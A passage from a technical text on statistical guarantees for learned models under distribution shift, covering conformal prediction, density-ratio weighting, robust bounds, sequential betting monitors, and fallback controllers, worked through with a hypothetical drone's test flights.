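The most direct correction is to make the test resemble operation. The team could make 299 new flights, about 60 of them in strong wind, and state the 1% limit for their largest score. It could also try to build a matching set from its existing flights. Only six of those were in strong wind, so the set could include just 24 others, and 30 flights cannot support a limit below 9.5%.

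Adding flights works better than discarding them. Another 67 flights in strong wind would bring the total to 366, a fifth of them in strong wind, and lower the limit to 0.8%. Fixing the number of flights in each wind class does not weaken the guarantee. If errors exceed a bound with probability p₁ in one class and p₂ in the other, all the test errors lie below it with probability (1 − p₁)^n₁·(1 − p₂)^n₂. This is at most (1 − p)^N, where p is the average probability of exceeding the bound over all N flights.

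A matched test is valid for only one mix. If a new customer flies in strong wind half the time, the team has to correct the bound again. It can avoid this by setting a separate bound for each wind class. For a 1% limit at 95% confidence, that takes 299 flights in each class, or 598 for two classes. The limits then hold for any share of strong wind, provided that flights within each class resemble the tested ones. The controller can also use a smaller margin when the wind is light. With 20 classes, the team would need 5,980 flights.

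The team cannot keep dividing the classes until each condition has its own bound. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) cites proofs that when conditions vary continuously, any method that guarantees a success rate for every possible distribution at almost every exact condition must give intervals of infinite average length. A practical method must therefore group conditions or guarantee only an average over them.

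### Split conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns ranked held-out errors into a bound that a new case satisfies with a chosen probability. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered it in the 1990s. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps, where p is the permitted probability of exceeding the bound:

1. Fit the model to one set of data and leave it unchanged.
2. Measure its error on N other cases and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
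3. Take the error at position (1 − p)(N + 1), rounded up, as the bound. If that position is N + 1, the bound is infinite.
4. For each new case, state that the true output lies within this distance of the prediction.

The proof extends the symmetry argument for the largest error to every rank. It requires the N cases and the new one to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

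With 299 flights and p = 1%, the bound is the 297th-smallest score, which is the third-largest and just above 0.37. With fewer than 99 flights, there is no finite 99% bound.

This bound is a prediction limit, so the 99% is an average over test sets. For the third-largest of 299 scores, the exceedance probability is at most 1% in only about 58% of test sets. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore also requires a stated confidence, as the formula for N independent tests does. For a 90% bound at 95% confidence, its exact method needs 29 cases, the same number as that formula, while two simpler approximations need 170 and 172. Feng and colleagues also use conformal prediction with a stated confidence for their safety scores.

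A team can also run the four steps separately in each group of conditions. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) calls this Mondrian conformal prediction. Cases then need to be exchangeable only within their group.

### Weighting the test cases

Tibshirani and colleagues adapted the method to a known change in the mix of conditions. Suppose someone shuffles the N test cases together with the new case and hides which one is new. If all the cases came from the same distribution, each would be equally likely to be the new one. If the new case instead came from the operating distribution, each case's probability of being the new one would be proportional to its density ratio, w(x). A strong-wind flight with a ratio of 10 would be about 12 times as likely to be the new one as a lighter-wind flight with a ratio of 0.816.

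Each test error therefore gets a share of

w(xᵢ) / [w(x₁) + … + w(x_N) + w(x)],

where x is the condition of the new case. The remaining share, w(x) divided by the same total, belongs to the new case. Its error is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. The bound is the smallest error at which the shares of all errors up to and including it add up to at least 1 − p.

For the drone, the calculation is as follows:

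1. The six strong-wind flights contribute 6 × 10 = 60 and the other 293 contribute 293 × 0.816 = 239, for a total of 299.
2. A new flight in strong wind adds 10. Its share is 10/309, or 3.2%, and all of it falls on the infinite error. The finite errors make up only 96.8%, so no finite 99% bound exists.
3. A new flight in lighter wind adds 0.816. Its share is 0.27%, so a finite 99% bound exists.

The bound for lighter wind is the third-largest score if the three largest scores all came from lighter-wind flights. If the largest score came from a strong-wind flight, that flight's share is 3.3%, so the bound is 0.40.

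A controller cannot use an infinite bound, but the bound is correct because six flights are too few to support a 99% claim about strong wind. The team would have to keep the drone on the ground in strong wind, make more test flights or accept a lower success rate.

At 95%, the bound in strong wind is finite, but this percentage is also an average over all flights in operation. Suppose that errors in strong wind are always larger than those in lighter wind. The 95% bound for strong wind is then the largest score from the six strong-wind flights, which a seventh such flight would exceed with probability 1/7, or 14%. Strong-wind flights that exceed the bound make up only 2.9% of all flights, so the average stays within the permitted 5%. A team that requires 95% in strong wind alone needs a separate bound, based on at least 19 strong-wind flights.

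The table compares the minimum number of flights needed for a finite 99% bound in strong wind. These figures are averages over test sets. With a matched test or separate bounds, stating the result with 95% confidence would take about three times as many flights.

| Method | Test flights | Of these, in strong wind | What the 99% applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| New test with the operating mix | 99 | 20 | All flights in operation |
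| Separate bounds, equal numbers in each class | 198 | 99 | Each wind class |
| Original mix, weighted | 990 | 20 | All flights in operation |
| Separate bounds, original mix | 4,950 | 99 | Each wind class |

Weighting is therefore an inefficient substitute for choosing the right tests. It is most useful when the team already has many tests and cannot easily make more.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements from NASA airfoils. They fitted a linear model to a quarter of the data and calculated a 90% bound from another quarter. They then drew new cases from the rest, making low frequencies more common, among other changes. They repeated the experiment with 5,000 random splits. Without a shift, the ordinary conformal bound held in 90.2% of cases. With the shift, it held in 82.2%, and weighting by the true density ratios raised this to 90.8%.

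The success rate varied more from split to split after weighting, because a few heavily weighted cases strongly influenced the bound. A common formula for the *effective sample size* is (Σw)²/Σw². When Tibshirani and colleagues ran the unweighted method without a shift on this smaller number of cases, the success rate varied by almost the same amount. For the drone, the formula gives 113 flights instead of 299. Even 113 overstates the amount of data for strong wind, where the team has only six flights.

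### Estimating the density ratios

The drone team can calculate its ratios from two percentages, but most shifts involve several variables at once. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate the density ratio with a classifier trained to separate test conditions from operating conditions. If the classifier assigns probability c that a condition came from operation, the estimated ratio is proportional to c/(1 − c). A condition with c = 0.8 gets four times the weight of one with c = 0.5. The constant of proportionality cancels when the method calculates the shares.

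This requires a sample of operating conditions but no measurements of the model's error in operation. The team could therefore use customers' flight plans and local weather records before flying for those customers. In the airfoil experiment, estimated ratios worked about as well as the true ones, with an average success rate of 91.0% for both classifiers. That case was favourable because it had only five variables and the shift exactly suited one of the classifiers, logistic regression. The other, a random forest, did not assume a particular form of shift, but it sometimes gave much longer intervals.

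In about 2% of cases, the random forest also gave a probability of exactly 1, which implies an infinite ratio. Tibshirani and colleagues avoided this by limiting the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. The limit caps c/(1 − c) at 99, so it can understate the ratio for the conditions that most need extra weight.

Underestimating a ratio is dangerous because it can produce a finite bound that the data do not support. Suppose the drone team expects strong wind on 3% of flights when the true share is 20%. The ratio is then 1.5, the infinite error gets only 0.5% of the weight for a new strong-wind flight, and the same six flights now give a finite 99% bound. But strong wind is 6.7 times as common as the team assumed, so the probability of exceeding the bound could be as high as 6.7%. Overestimating the share of strong wind mostly makes the strong-wind bound too large or leaves it infinite.

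Estimation also gets harder as the number of variables grows. Tibshirani and colleagues show how to avoid some of this difficulty when the whole shift comes from one simple variable. In their example, one hospital wants prediction intervals from another but does not want to disclose which of its patients have a sensitive characteristic. It reports only the proportion who have it. This is enough to calculate the weights if patients with the characteristic are alike in both hospitals, and so are patients without it. A drone customer could similarly report how often it flies in strong wind without handing over its flight logs.

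Weighting cannot help with a condition that is absent from the test. If the team made no flights in rain, it has no errors from rain to multiply. Tibshirani and colleagues therefore require that every condition that can occur in operation can also occur in the test. A violation of this requirement may go unnoticed when a classifier is used. Suppose all the strong-wind tests took place at 8 m/s, but operation includes wind of 12 m/s. Logistic regression fits a smooth curve, so it still gives a finite ratio at 12 m/s, and the bound then relies on errors measured at lower speeds.

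The method also assumes that a given condition produces the same distribution of errors as before, and new propellers would change that distribution. Another version is for *label shift*, in which some outputs become more common but the conditions that go with each output stay the same. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits this version to Podkopaev and Ramdas.

### Shifts of limited size but unknown direction

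A team may expect operating conditions to change without knowing which ones will become more common. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) calculates a bound that holds for every distribution within a distance ρ of the test distribution. The user chooses ρ and can measure distance in several ways. One measure is the average over the test distribution of ½(t − 1)², where t is the ratio of the new distribution's density to the test distribution's density.

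Suppose that a share β of errors lies within some bound in the test, and that this share falls to z in operation. The cheapest way to produce such a fall is to make all the errors above the bound more common by one factor and all the others less common by another. The distance is then

(β − z)² / [2β(1 − β)].

Any other shift with the same effect has at least this distance. Setting it equal to ρ and solving for z gives the lowest possible success rate in operation:

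z = β − √(2ρβ(1 − β)).

To get a 99% bound, the team finds the β for which z is 99% and uses the test error at level β instead of at 99%. The correction does not depend on the shape of the error distribution.

The next table shows how this affects the number of tests the drone team needs. Each row starts with strong wind on 2% of flights and uses the smallest ρ that covers the stated increase. The last column gives the number of tests needed if the team knows that the change will be in how often strong wind occurs and weights its flights accordingly.

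| Strong wind in operation | ρ | Level β for a 99% bound | Tests needed, unknown direction | Tests needed, known shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.0026 | 99.5% | 200 | 150 |
| 5% | 0.023 | 99.84% | 640 | 250 |
| 20% | 0.83 | 99.994% | 16,700 | 990 |

For the smallest shift, the team already has enough flights, and its largest score of 0.40 is a valid 99% bound. For the shift it expects, the team would need about 17 times as many tests if it ignored what it knows about the shift's direction. In return, the bound would hold for any other shift within the same distance. This includes changes that weighting cannot handle, such as new propellers, if they alter the distribution of errors by no more than ρ.

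The difficult part is choosing ρ. Cauchois and colleagues suggest taking it from differences within the test data, on the grounds that future data may shift as far as the groups already present differ from one another. One of their procedures has three steps:

1. On half of the data, use linear regression to find the direction in the space of conditions along which errors grow fastest.
2. On the other half, look at slices of the data across that direction, each holding at least a chosen share of the cases, and find the one where the bound fails most often.
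3. Raise the bound until it reaches the target rate even in the worst slice, then calculate the ρ to which the new bound corresponds.

They describe their approach to estimating the shift as well motivated but heuristic. The estimate depends heavily on the smallest slice permitted. If the drone team allowed slices of 2%, the worst one might consist of six flights, far too few to show a 99% success rate. The approach also cannot detect a change larger than any difference within the data.

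Setting ρ to zero is hard to justify even after a careful test. Cauchois and colleagues cite a study that built new test sets for two standard image-recognition benchmarks using the original procedures. Published models lost between 3% and 15% of their accuracy on one and more than 11% on the other. A team that repeats its own test at a new site with a different crew could use the difference between the errors in the two tests as a rough minimum for the shift it should allow.

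A bound that allows for the worst possible shift can be much larger than the actual shift requires. In *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, Xu, Xie and Chen (2025) try to reduce this excess by combining density-ratio weights with training that brings the two error distributions closer together. On six data sets, their prediction sets were on average 37% smaller than those of a worst-case method, but the success rate fell short of the target by 3.2%. That may be acceptable with a 90% target, but with a 99% target, a shortfall of 3.2 percentage points would mean that 4.2% of cases exceeded the bound instead of 1%.

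### Small changes to every error

New hardware may change every error slightly instead of making some conditions more common. Long and colleagues measure this kind of shift with a *Wasserstein distance*. In the version they use, it is the smallest number η for which someone could pair the errors in the test with those in operation so that no pair differs by more than η. If a test error is within the bound, the operating error paired with it is within the bound plus η. The correction is therefore simple:

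bound in operation = bound from the test + η.

The success rate and the confidence stay the same. The user must supply η. Long and colleagues suggest taking it from prior knowledge or extra validation data, or trying several values to see how the bound changes.

The team could get η for the drone's new propellers from a test bench. If the propellers change the total force on the 2 kg drone by at most 0.1 N under any command, the acceleration changes by at most 0.05 m/s², and so does the model's error. The team can then state with 95% confidence that at most 1% of flights with the new propellers, in the original mix of weather, would score above 0.45. To make this claim, the team would need a reason to believe that 0.1 N is a true maximum.

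This correction is unsuitable for a change in the weather. If strong-wind flights scored 0.3 higher than all the others and became even slightly more common, some pairs would have to differ by 0.3, so η would have to be 0.3.

Long and colleagues combine the two kinds of change by also allowing a share s of cases to change by any amount. The probability that an error in operation exceeds the bound plus η is then at most s higher than the probability that an error under test conditions exceeds the bound. If s is 0.5%, the drone team must establish a limit of 0.5% in the test to keep its 1% limit in operation, which takes 598 flights instead of 299. If s is 1% or more, as it would be with rain on 3% of flights, no number of dry test flights can support the 1% limit.

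Long and colleagues also examine using a Wasserstein margin to allow for a small sample, instead of the higher rank that conformal prediction uses. In simulations with 1,000 cases and a 90% target, one conformal method gave bounds 4% to 22% above the true value, depending on the distribution, while tuned Wasserstein margins gave bounds 3% to 10% above it. But a guaranteed margin requires a lower limit on the density of the errors, which the user rarely knows, and a tuned margin has no guarantee. They therefore recommend conformal prediction as the default.

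### Conditions that drift while testing continues

All these corrections assume that the test cases share one distribution. In a long test programme, the drone's motors wear and the seasons change, so older flights may represent future operation less well than recent ones. Barber and colleagues calculate how much such changes can reduce the success rate.

The user gives each test case a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, with higher weights for cases that should resemble the new one. The new case has a weight of 1, which the method again places on an infinite error. The weights must be fixed in advance and cannot depend on the errors. Let dᵢ be the total variation distance between the distribution of the full list of errors and its distribution after the new case and test case i swap places. Then

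P(new error is within the bound) ≥ 1 − p − Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ).

If the cases are exchangeable, swapping them does not change their joint distribution, so every dᵢ is zero and the weights do not weaken the guarantee. Weighting by density ratio, in contrast, loses its guarantee if the estimated ratios are wrong. For independent cases, dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of case i and the new case.

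A natural choice is to multiply the weight by a factor r, slightly below 1, for each step back in time. Barber and colleagues show that the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − r) if the distribution moves by at most ε per step, and at most r^k if it changed abruptly k steps ago and has been stable since. With r = 0.99, the second limit is still 37% after 100 flights and takes 459 flights to fall below 1%. A team that knows when the change happened should discard the earlier flights.

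Barber and colleagues tested the method on 3,444 readings of electricity use and prices in two Australian states, collected over two and a half years. They used a linear model to predict how much electricity passed between the states, and refitted it as new readings arrived. With a 90% target, the ordinary method's intervals contained the true value 85.2% of the time. Weighting the errors with r = 0.99 raised this to 89.0% and made the intervals about 7% wider. When they also gave recent readings more weight in fitting the model, the rate was 89.3% and the intervals were 7% narrower than the ordinary method's. When they shuffled the readings, which removed the drift, the ordinary method reached 89.9%.

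The drone team has less room for such weighting because its target is stricter and it has fewer cases. With r = 0.99, the weights of the 299 flights add up to only 94. The infinite error then has a share of 1/95, or 1.05%, so there is no finite 99% bound. With r = 0.995, a finite bound exists. If the distribution drifted by 0.01 percentage points per flight, or about 3 points over the whole test, these weights would reduce the maximum loss from 3.0 to 2.3 percentage points. That would raise the guaranteed success rate from 96.0% to 96.7%, still well short of 99%.

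## Monitoring the error in operation and restricting use

Corrections for changed conditions depend on figures the team supplies in advance, such as a density ratio or the largest shift it expects. Once the drone is flying for customers, the team can use its flight logs to check whether those figures were right. In *residual monitoring*, the team compares each prediction with the measured outcome. For the drone, the team scores every flight as in the original test and records whether the score is above 0.40 m/s².

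If any flight scores above the controller's tolerance of 0.50, the team should restrict the drone at once. The 1% limit allows some scores between 0.40 and 0.50, so the team needs a rule for deciding when there are too many.

### Testing a promised rate of 1%

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, treat the problem as a series of bets against the promised rate. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1. Let z be 1 if a flight exceeds the bound and 0 if it does not. After each flight, the monitor multiplies the wealth by

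1 + λ(z − 0.01),

where λ is the size of the bet, fixed before the flight. If the chance of an exceedance is at most 1% on every flight, whatever happened on earlier flights, the gambler cannot expect to make a profit. The probability of ever reaching a wealth of 20 is then at most 1/20. Otherwise, a gambler who stopped at 20 would make a profit on average. An alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of being false over the whole life of the drone, however often the team checks.

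With λ = 4, each flight within the bound multiplies the wealth by 0.96 and each exceedance multiplies it by 4.96. Two exceedances in the first 7 flights trigger an alarm, as do three in the first 47 or four in the first 87. The next table gives the approximate average number of flights before an alarm.

| True exceedance rate | λ = 1 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 830 | Often no alarm |
| 5% | 130 | 90 |
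| 10% | 55 | 30 |

A large bet detects a large increase sooner but can miss a small one. The team can avoid choosing between a large and a small bet by putting half the initial wealth on each and monitoring the total, which is still a fair game.

The team should investigate every alarm, because an alarm does not identify its cause. Conditions may have changed, or the original 299 flights may have been one of the 5% of test sets that give too low a maximum. Exceedances may also cluster. If they occur mostly on windy days, the chance of one on such a day is above 1% even when the yearly average is not, and the monitor may raise an alarm.

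The true error may only become available later, for example if the team downloads the logs once a week. The test still works, but the drone keeps flying in the meantime. At ten flights a day, a weekly download could delay the test's result by as many as 70 additional flights. The team should again count flights with missing logs as exceedances.

### Repeated checks and false alarms

An ordinary significance test limits false alarms only if the team runs it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulates runs of 200 fair coin flips and applies a standard test with a 5% false-alarm rate after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 flips. At least one of the five checks gave a false alarm in 16.5% of runs. A betting test on the same kind of data gave a false alarm in 3.1% of runs.

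In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) found the same problem when they recalculated an ordinary confidence bound as each new observation arrived. Dividing the permitted false-alarm rate among the checks solves the problem but makes the test less sensitive than the betting method.

The difference can be large in practice. *Who Drifted* (2026) monitors pipelines in which one language model grades the output of another. A z-test on a rolling window of recent data, which the paper calls the industry default, raised false alarms in 75% of streams without drift on one data set and 67% on the other. An older method, the Page–Hinkley test, stayed within its false-alarm limit after calibration but missed a subtle change. The betting test stayed within its limit without calibration data and detected all the changes, provided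 it had enough reference cases.

Continuous betting is slow to detect a rise in the exceedance rate after a long run without exceedances. If the drone makes 500 flights without an exceedance, then with λ = 4 the wealth falls to about a billionth. If the exceedance rate then jumps to 10%, the alarm takes nearly 200 flights instead of 30. To avoid this delay, the monitor can start a new test at every flight and raise an alarm when any test reaches its threshold. With a fixed λ, this is equivalent to resetting the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) also uses restarts, in a monitor for credit-risk models.

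Restarting removes the 5% limit on the probability of ever having a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite Lorden's result that the average number of cases before a false alarm is then at least the threshold. A threshold of 20 would therefore guarantee only that false alarms are at least 20 flights apart on average. With a threshold of 10,000, the average is at least 10,000 flights, and detecting a jump to 10% takes about 80 flights.

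### Changes that an overall rate can hide

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tests whether the environment lies within a set of permitted models. A monitor that tested for perfect agreement between the model and the environment would eventually raise an alarm for almost any learned model. In the paper's running example, an agent moves left or right along a line, and each move succeeds with a probability between 65% and 85% in the permitted models. Wind then moves the success rates outside this range, to 95% for moves to the right and 55% for moves to the left.

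If the agent moves equally often in both directions, 75% of its moves succeed, which is in the middle of the permitted range. A monitor that recorded only the overall success rate would not detect the wind, but one that also recorded the direction of each move could. In experiments on 925 monitoring problems in 23 environments, Kurečka and colleagues found that giving their monitors more informative features of this kind significantly reduced the number of undetected mismatches.

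The drone team could similarly keep separate records for strong and light wind. Each record has its own chance of a false alarm, so the team would raise each alarm threshold from 20 to 40 to keep the total chance at 5%.

### Adaptive conformal inference

A monitor raises an alarm but leaves the bound unchanged. *Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjusts the bound after every case. It starts from the ranked errors of split conformal prediction, but replaces the fixed permitted rate p with a working rate p(t). The bound for case t is the error that a share 1 − p(t) of the held-out errors do not exceed. After the outcome, the update is

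p(t+1) = p(t) + γ(p − err(t)),

where err(t) is 1 if the case exceeded its bound and 0 otherwise. An exceedance lowers the working rate, which raises the next bound. The step size γ determines how quickly the method reacts. Gibbs and Candès use 0.005.

With p = 1%, the drone's bound starts at the third-largest of the 299 scores, just above 0.37. Each flight that exceeds the bound lowers the working rate by 0.495 percentage points, and each flight within the bound raises it by 0.005 points. After one exceedance, the bound is the second-largest score. After two in a row, it is the largest, 0.40. A third in a row makes the working rate negative and the bound infinite for the next 97 flights. The method cannot give a finite bound above 0.40 unless the team adds new, larger errors to the list.

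The method's guarantee requires no assumption about how conditions change. The working rate never falls below −γ, because a negative rate gives an infinite bound, which no case can exceed. It never rises above 1 + γ for the opposite reason. The updates therefore cannot keep adding up in one direction, and over T cases

|share of exceedances − p| ≤ [max(p(1), 1 − p(1)) + γ]/(γT).

For the drone, the right-hand side is 199/T. After 10,000 flights, the share of exceedances is at most about 3%. The team would need 199,000 flights to be sure that the share is within 0.1 percentage points of 1%.

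The guarantee covers only the long-run average exceedance rate. A rule that gave an infinite bound for 99 of every 100 flights and a bound of zero for the other would have an exceedance rate of 1%, but it would give no useful information about any flight. The update also does not depend on the size of an exceedance, so errors of 0.41 and 2 change the next bound by the same amount.

The method is more useful when an occasional miss is tolerable. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the daily volatility of 12 stocks with a target success rate of 90%. For the four stocks they plotted, the success rate over two-year windows stayed within the range expected from chance. With a fixed working rate, it strayed far from 90%, for example for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They chose those four because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method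 also did well on the other eight.

### Disturbance sets that grow in use

A robust controller can use operating data to update the set of errors it allows for. In *Learning-based Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control*, the algorithm checks the latest disturbance at every step and changes the set only if the disturbance lies outside it. The new set is the smallest one of the same shape that contains both the old set and the new disturbance. In 30 simulated runs of 10,000 steps, each starting with 10 observations, the average size of the set approached that of the smallest set of this shape that contains every possible disturbance.

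A larger set can leave the controller with no permitted action. Suppose the drone is flying towards a wall at 4 m/s, and the learned model predicts that full braking slows it by 2 m/s². With an error bound of 0.50 m/s², the guaranteed deceleration is 1.5 m/s², and the drone needs up to 5.3 m to stop. If a new measurement raises the bound to 1.0 m/s², the guaranteed deceleration falls to 1.0 m/s² and the stopping distance rises to as much as 8 m. A drone 6 m from the wall therefore loses its provably safe plan when the bound is updated. It may still stop in time, since it needs only 4 m if the model is right.

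The paper on rigid tubes gives an upper limit on the probability of this problem. If the controller has a permitted plan now, it will also have one at the next step unless the next disturbance falls outside the set. For a two-variable system with 5,000 observations, the chance of such a disturbance is no more than about 0.23% per step, with 99.5% confidence, but the risk accumulates over many steps.

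*Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2023) proposes a controller that normally chooses commands that are safe even after it subtracts a margin for model error. When no such command exists, it adds the margin instead and applies the command that would be safest if the uncertainty turned out favourably. It then measures the result and updates the model. The paper proves that, with a chosen probability, this restores a safe command before the system becomes unsafe, provided the controller collects data fast enough.

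In simulation, a car following another car regained a permitted command after about 6 seconds and a quadrotor after about 2, and neither left its safe set. However, the controller could take a measurement every hundred-thousandth of a second, 2,000 times as often as the invented drone logs its readings. At lower sampling rates, some simulated runs failed, although fewer than with random commands. The proof also requires a known limit on the size and roughness of the unknown dynamics, as measured by a Gaussian process kernel.

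*Neural Barriers* (2026) also learns a correction to the dynamics during operation, and includes a limit D on the remaining error in the controller's safety constraint. Its safety guarantee depends on the error staying within D with the stated probability, so the designer still needs a sound way to choose D.

### Refusing, slowing down and handing over

The team can also restrict the drone to conditions in which the team has reason to trust the model. For example, the planner can check that the drone stays near tested states, as Knuth and colleagues do with their trusted domain.

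*Out-of-distribution detectors* generalize this check. They measure how unusual an input or a proposed action is, so they can work before the error is known. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) tested such checks on PushT, a robotic pushing task, using 700 normal sequences of 32 steps and 5,250 artificially altered ones. The simplest check, the average disagreement between a sequence and a learned model of the motion, had an AUROC of 0.982. Two more elaborate checks scored 0.957 and 0.972.

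These AUROCs are good, but AUROC does not measure how many false alarms an operator would get. If both groups had normally distributed scores with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.982 would catch about 74% of abnormal sequences at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If only one sequence in 1,000 were abnormal, 93% of its alarms would be false. Artificial alterations may also be easier to detect than real faults.

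An unusual input does not always cause a large error. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a digit-recognition network on images distorted in several ways. Motion blur and zigzag lines did not consistently harm its accuracy, but shifting the digits did, although people would probably consider this the mildest change. A detector that reacted to every visible change would often stop the system unnecessarily.

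Slowing down is often better than stopping when an alarm may be false, because the system can tolerate larger model errors at lower speeds. At 2 m/s, the drone can stop in 4 m even if the model overestimates its braking by 1.5 m/s², three times the usual tolerance.

If an alarm is more serious, the system can switch to a *fallback controller* that does not rely on the learned model. The drone's fallback controller might brake at full power, hover and land, using only the drone's sensors and a simple control law. Capone and colleagues note that most methods that guarantee safety with learned models need such a backup for states the main controller cannot handle.

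The fallback must take over early enough to work. Suppose tests show that it slows the drone by at least 1.2 m/s². From 4 m/s, the drone then needs at most 6.7 m to stop. If the handover takes half a second, the drone travels another 2 m first, so the main controller must hand over at least 8.7 m from the wall. The controller can check the drone's distance from the wall before every command. The figure of 1.2 m/s² is itself the worst result from a set of tests, but a single braking manoeuvre is easier to test thoroughly than everything the drone might do.

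### Acting before an error does harm

A monitor that measures errors reacts only after they have occurred. When the exceedance rate jumps to 10%, the betting test takes about 30 flights to raise the alarm, and about three of those flights exceed the bound. The alarm can protect only later flights, so it comes too late if one of those three crashes. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that even replanning 20 times a second does not bound the prediction error between updates. In its simulations, obstacles reverse direction at the edges of a corridor, contrary to the robot's predictions.

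This is less serious if the system can recover. A trader who has sold an option at the wrong price has already lost the money. A drone has some time, because an error in acceleration takes time to become an error in position. If the model's error jumps to 2 m/s², it exceeds the tolerance by 1.5 m/s². After half a second, that excess has moved the drone by 0.19 m and changed its speed by 0.75 m/s. A monitor that checks every reading can hand over to the fallback within that time, if the planned path leaves enough room for the displacement and for the fallback to remove the extra speed.

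The team could get an earlier warning by monitoring how often scores exceed 0.30, as they did on 30 of the 299 test flights. The true rate could be as high as 13.4%, at 95% confidence, so the team would test against that figure instead of the observed 10%. If the rate rose to 20%, a suitably chosen bet would detect the change after about 190 flights, compared with about 830 for a rise from 1% to 2% in scores above 0.40. The warning works only if the cause of the large errors also makes moderate errors more common, which might not be true of the rare combination of load and descent that produces an error of 2.

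The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes predictive monitors, which use a given or learned model to detect an imminent violation so that the system can halt and let a person intervene. If the monitor uses the same learned model as the controller, an error in that model can cause mistakes in both.

The most cautious approach is to enter new conditions only when a safe return is assured. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) keep a set of all the models consistent with the data so far. Every plan must satisfy the safety constraints and end in a set of states known to be safe, under all of these models. Among such plans, the controller looks for one that would reach an informative state under at least one model. The system then either reaches that state and learns from it, or departs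 from the predicted path, which shows which models were wrong. As models are ruled out, more plans qualify as safe.

Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the system stays safe throughout and learns the dynamics to a chosen accuracy in finite time, within limits set by the noise. They demonstrate the method on car racing and drone navigation. The proof requires the same kind of prior limit on the unknown dynamics that Capone and colleagues use. The method cannot discover a safe way of operating that can be reached only through unsafe ones.

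A team without such a limit can expand the domain in stages, using only the formula for independent tests. The drone team could start with wind up to 8 m/s, then make supervised flights at 8 to 10 m/s, at half speed and with the fallback ready. Half speed is safer but changes the operating distribution, so the team must repeat the tests at full speed before it claims a limit for full-speed flight. If the team plans ten stages and wants 95% confidence in all ten 1% limits together, it needs 99.5% confidence in each, which takes 528 flights per stage instead of 299.
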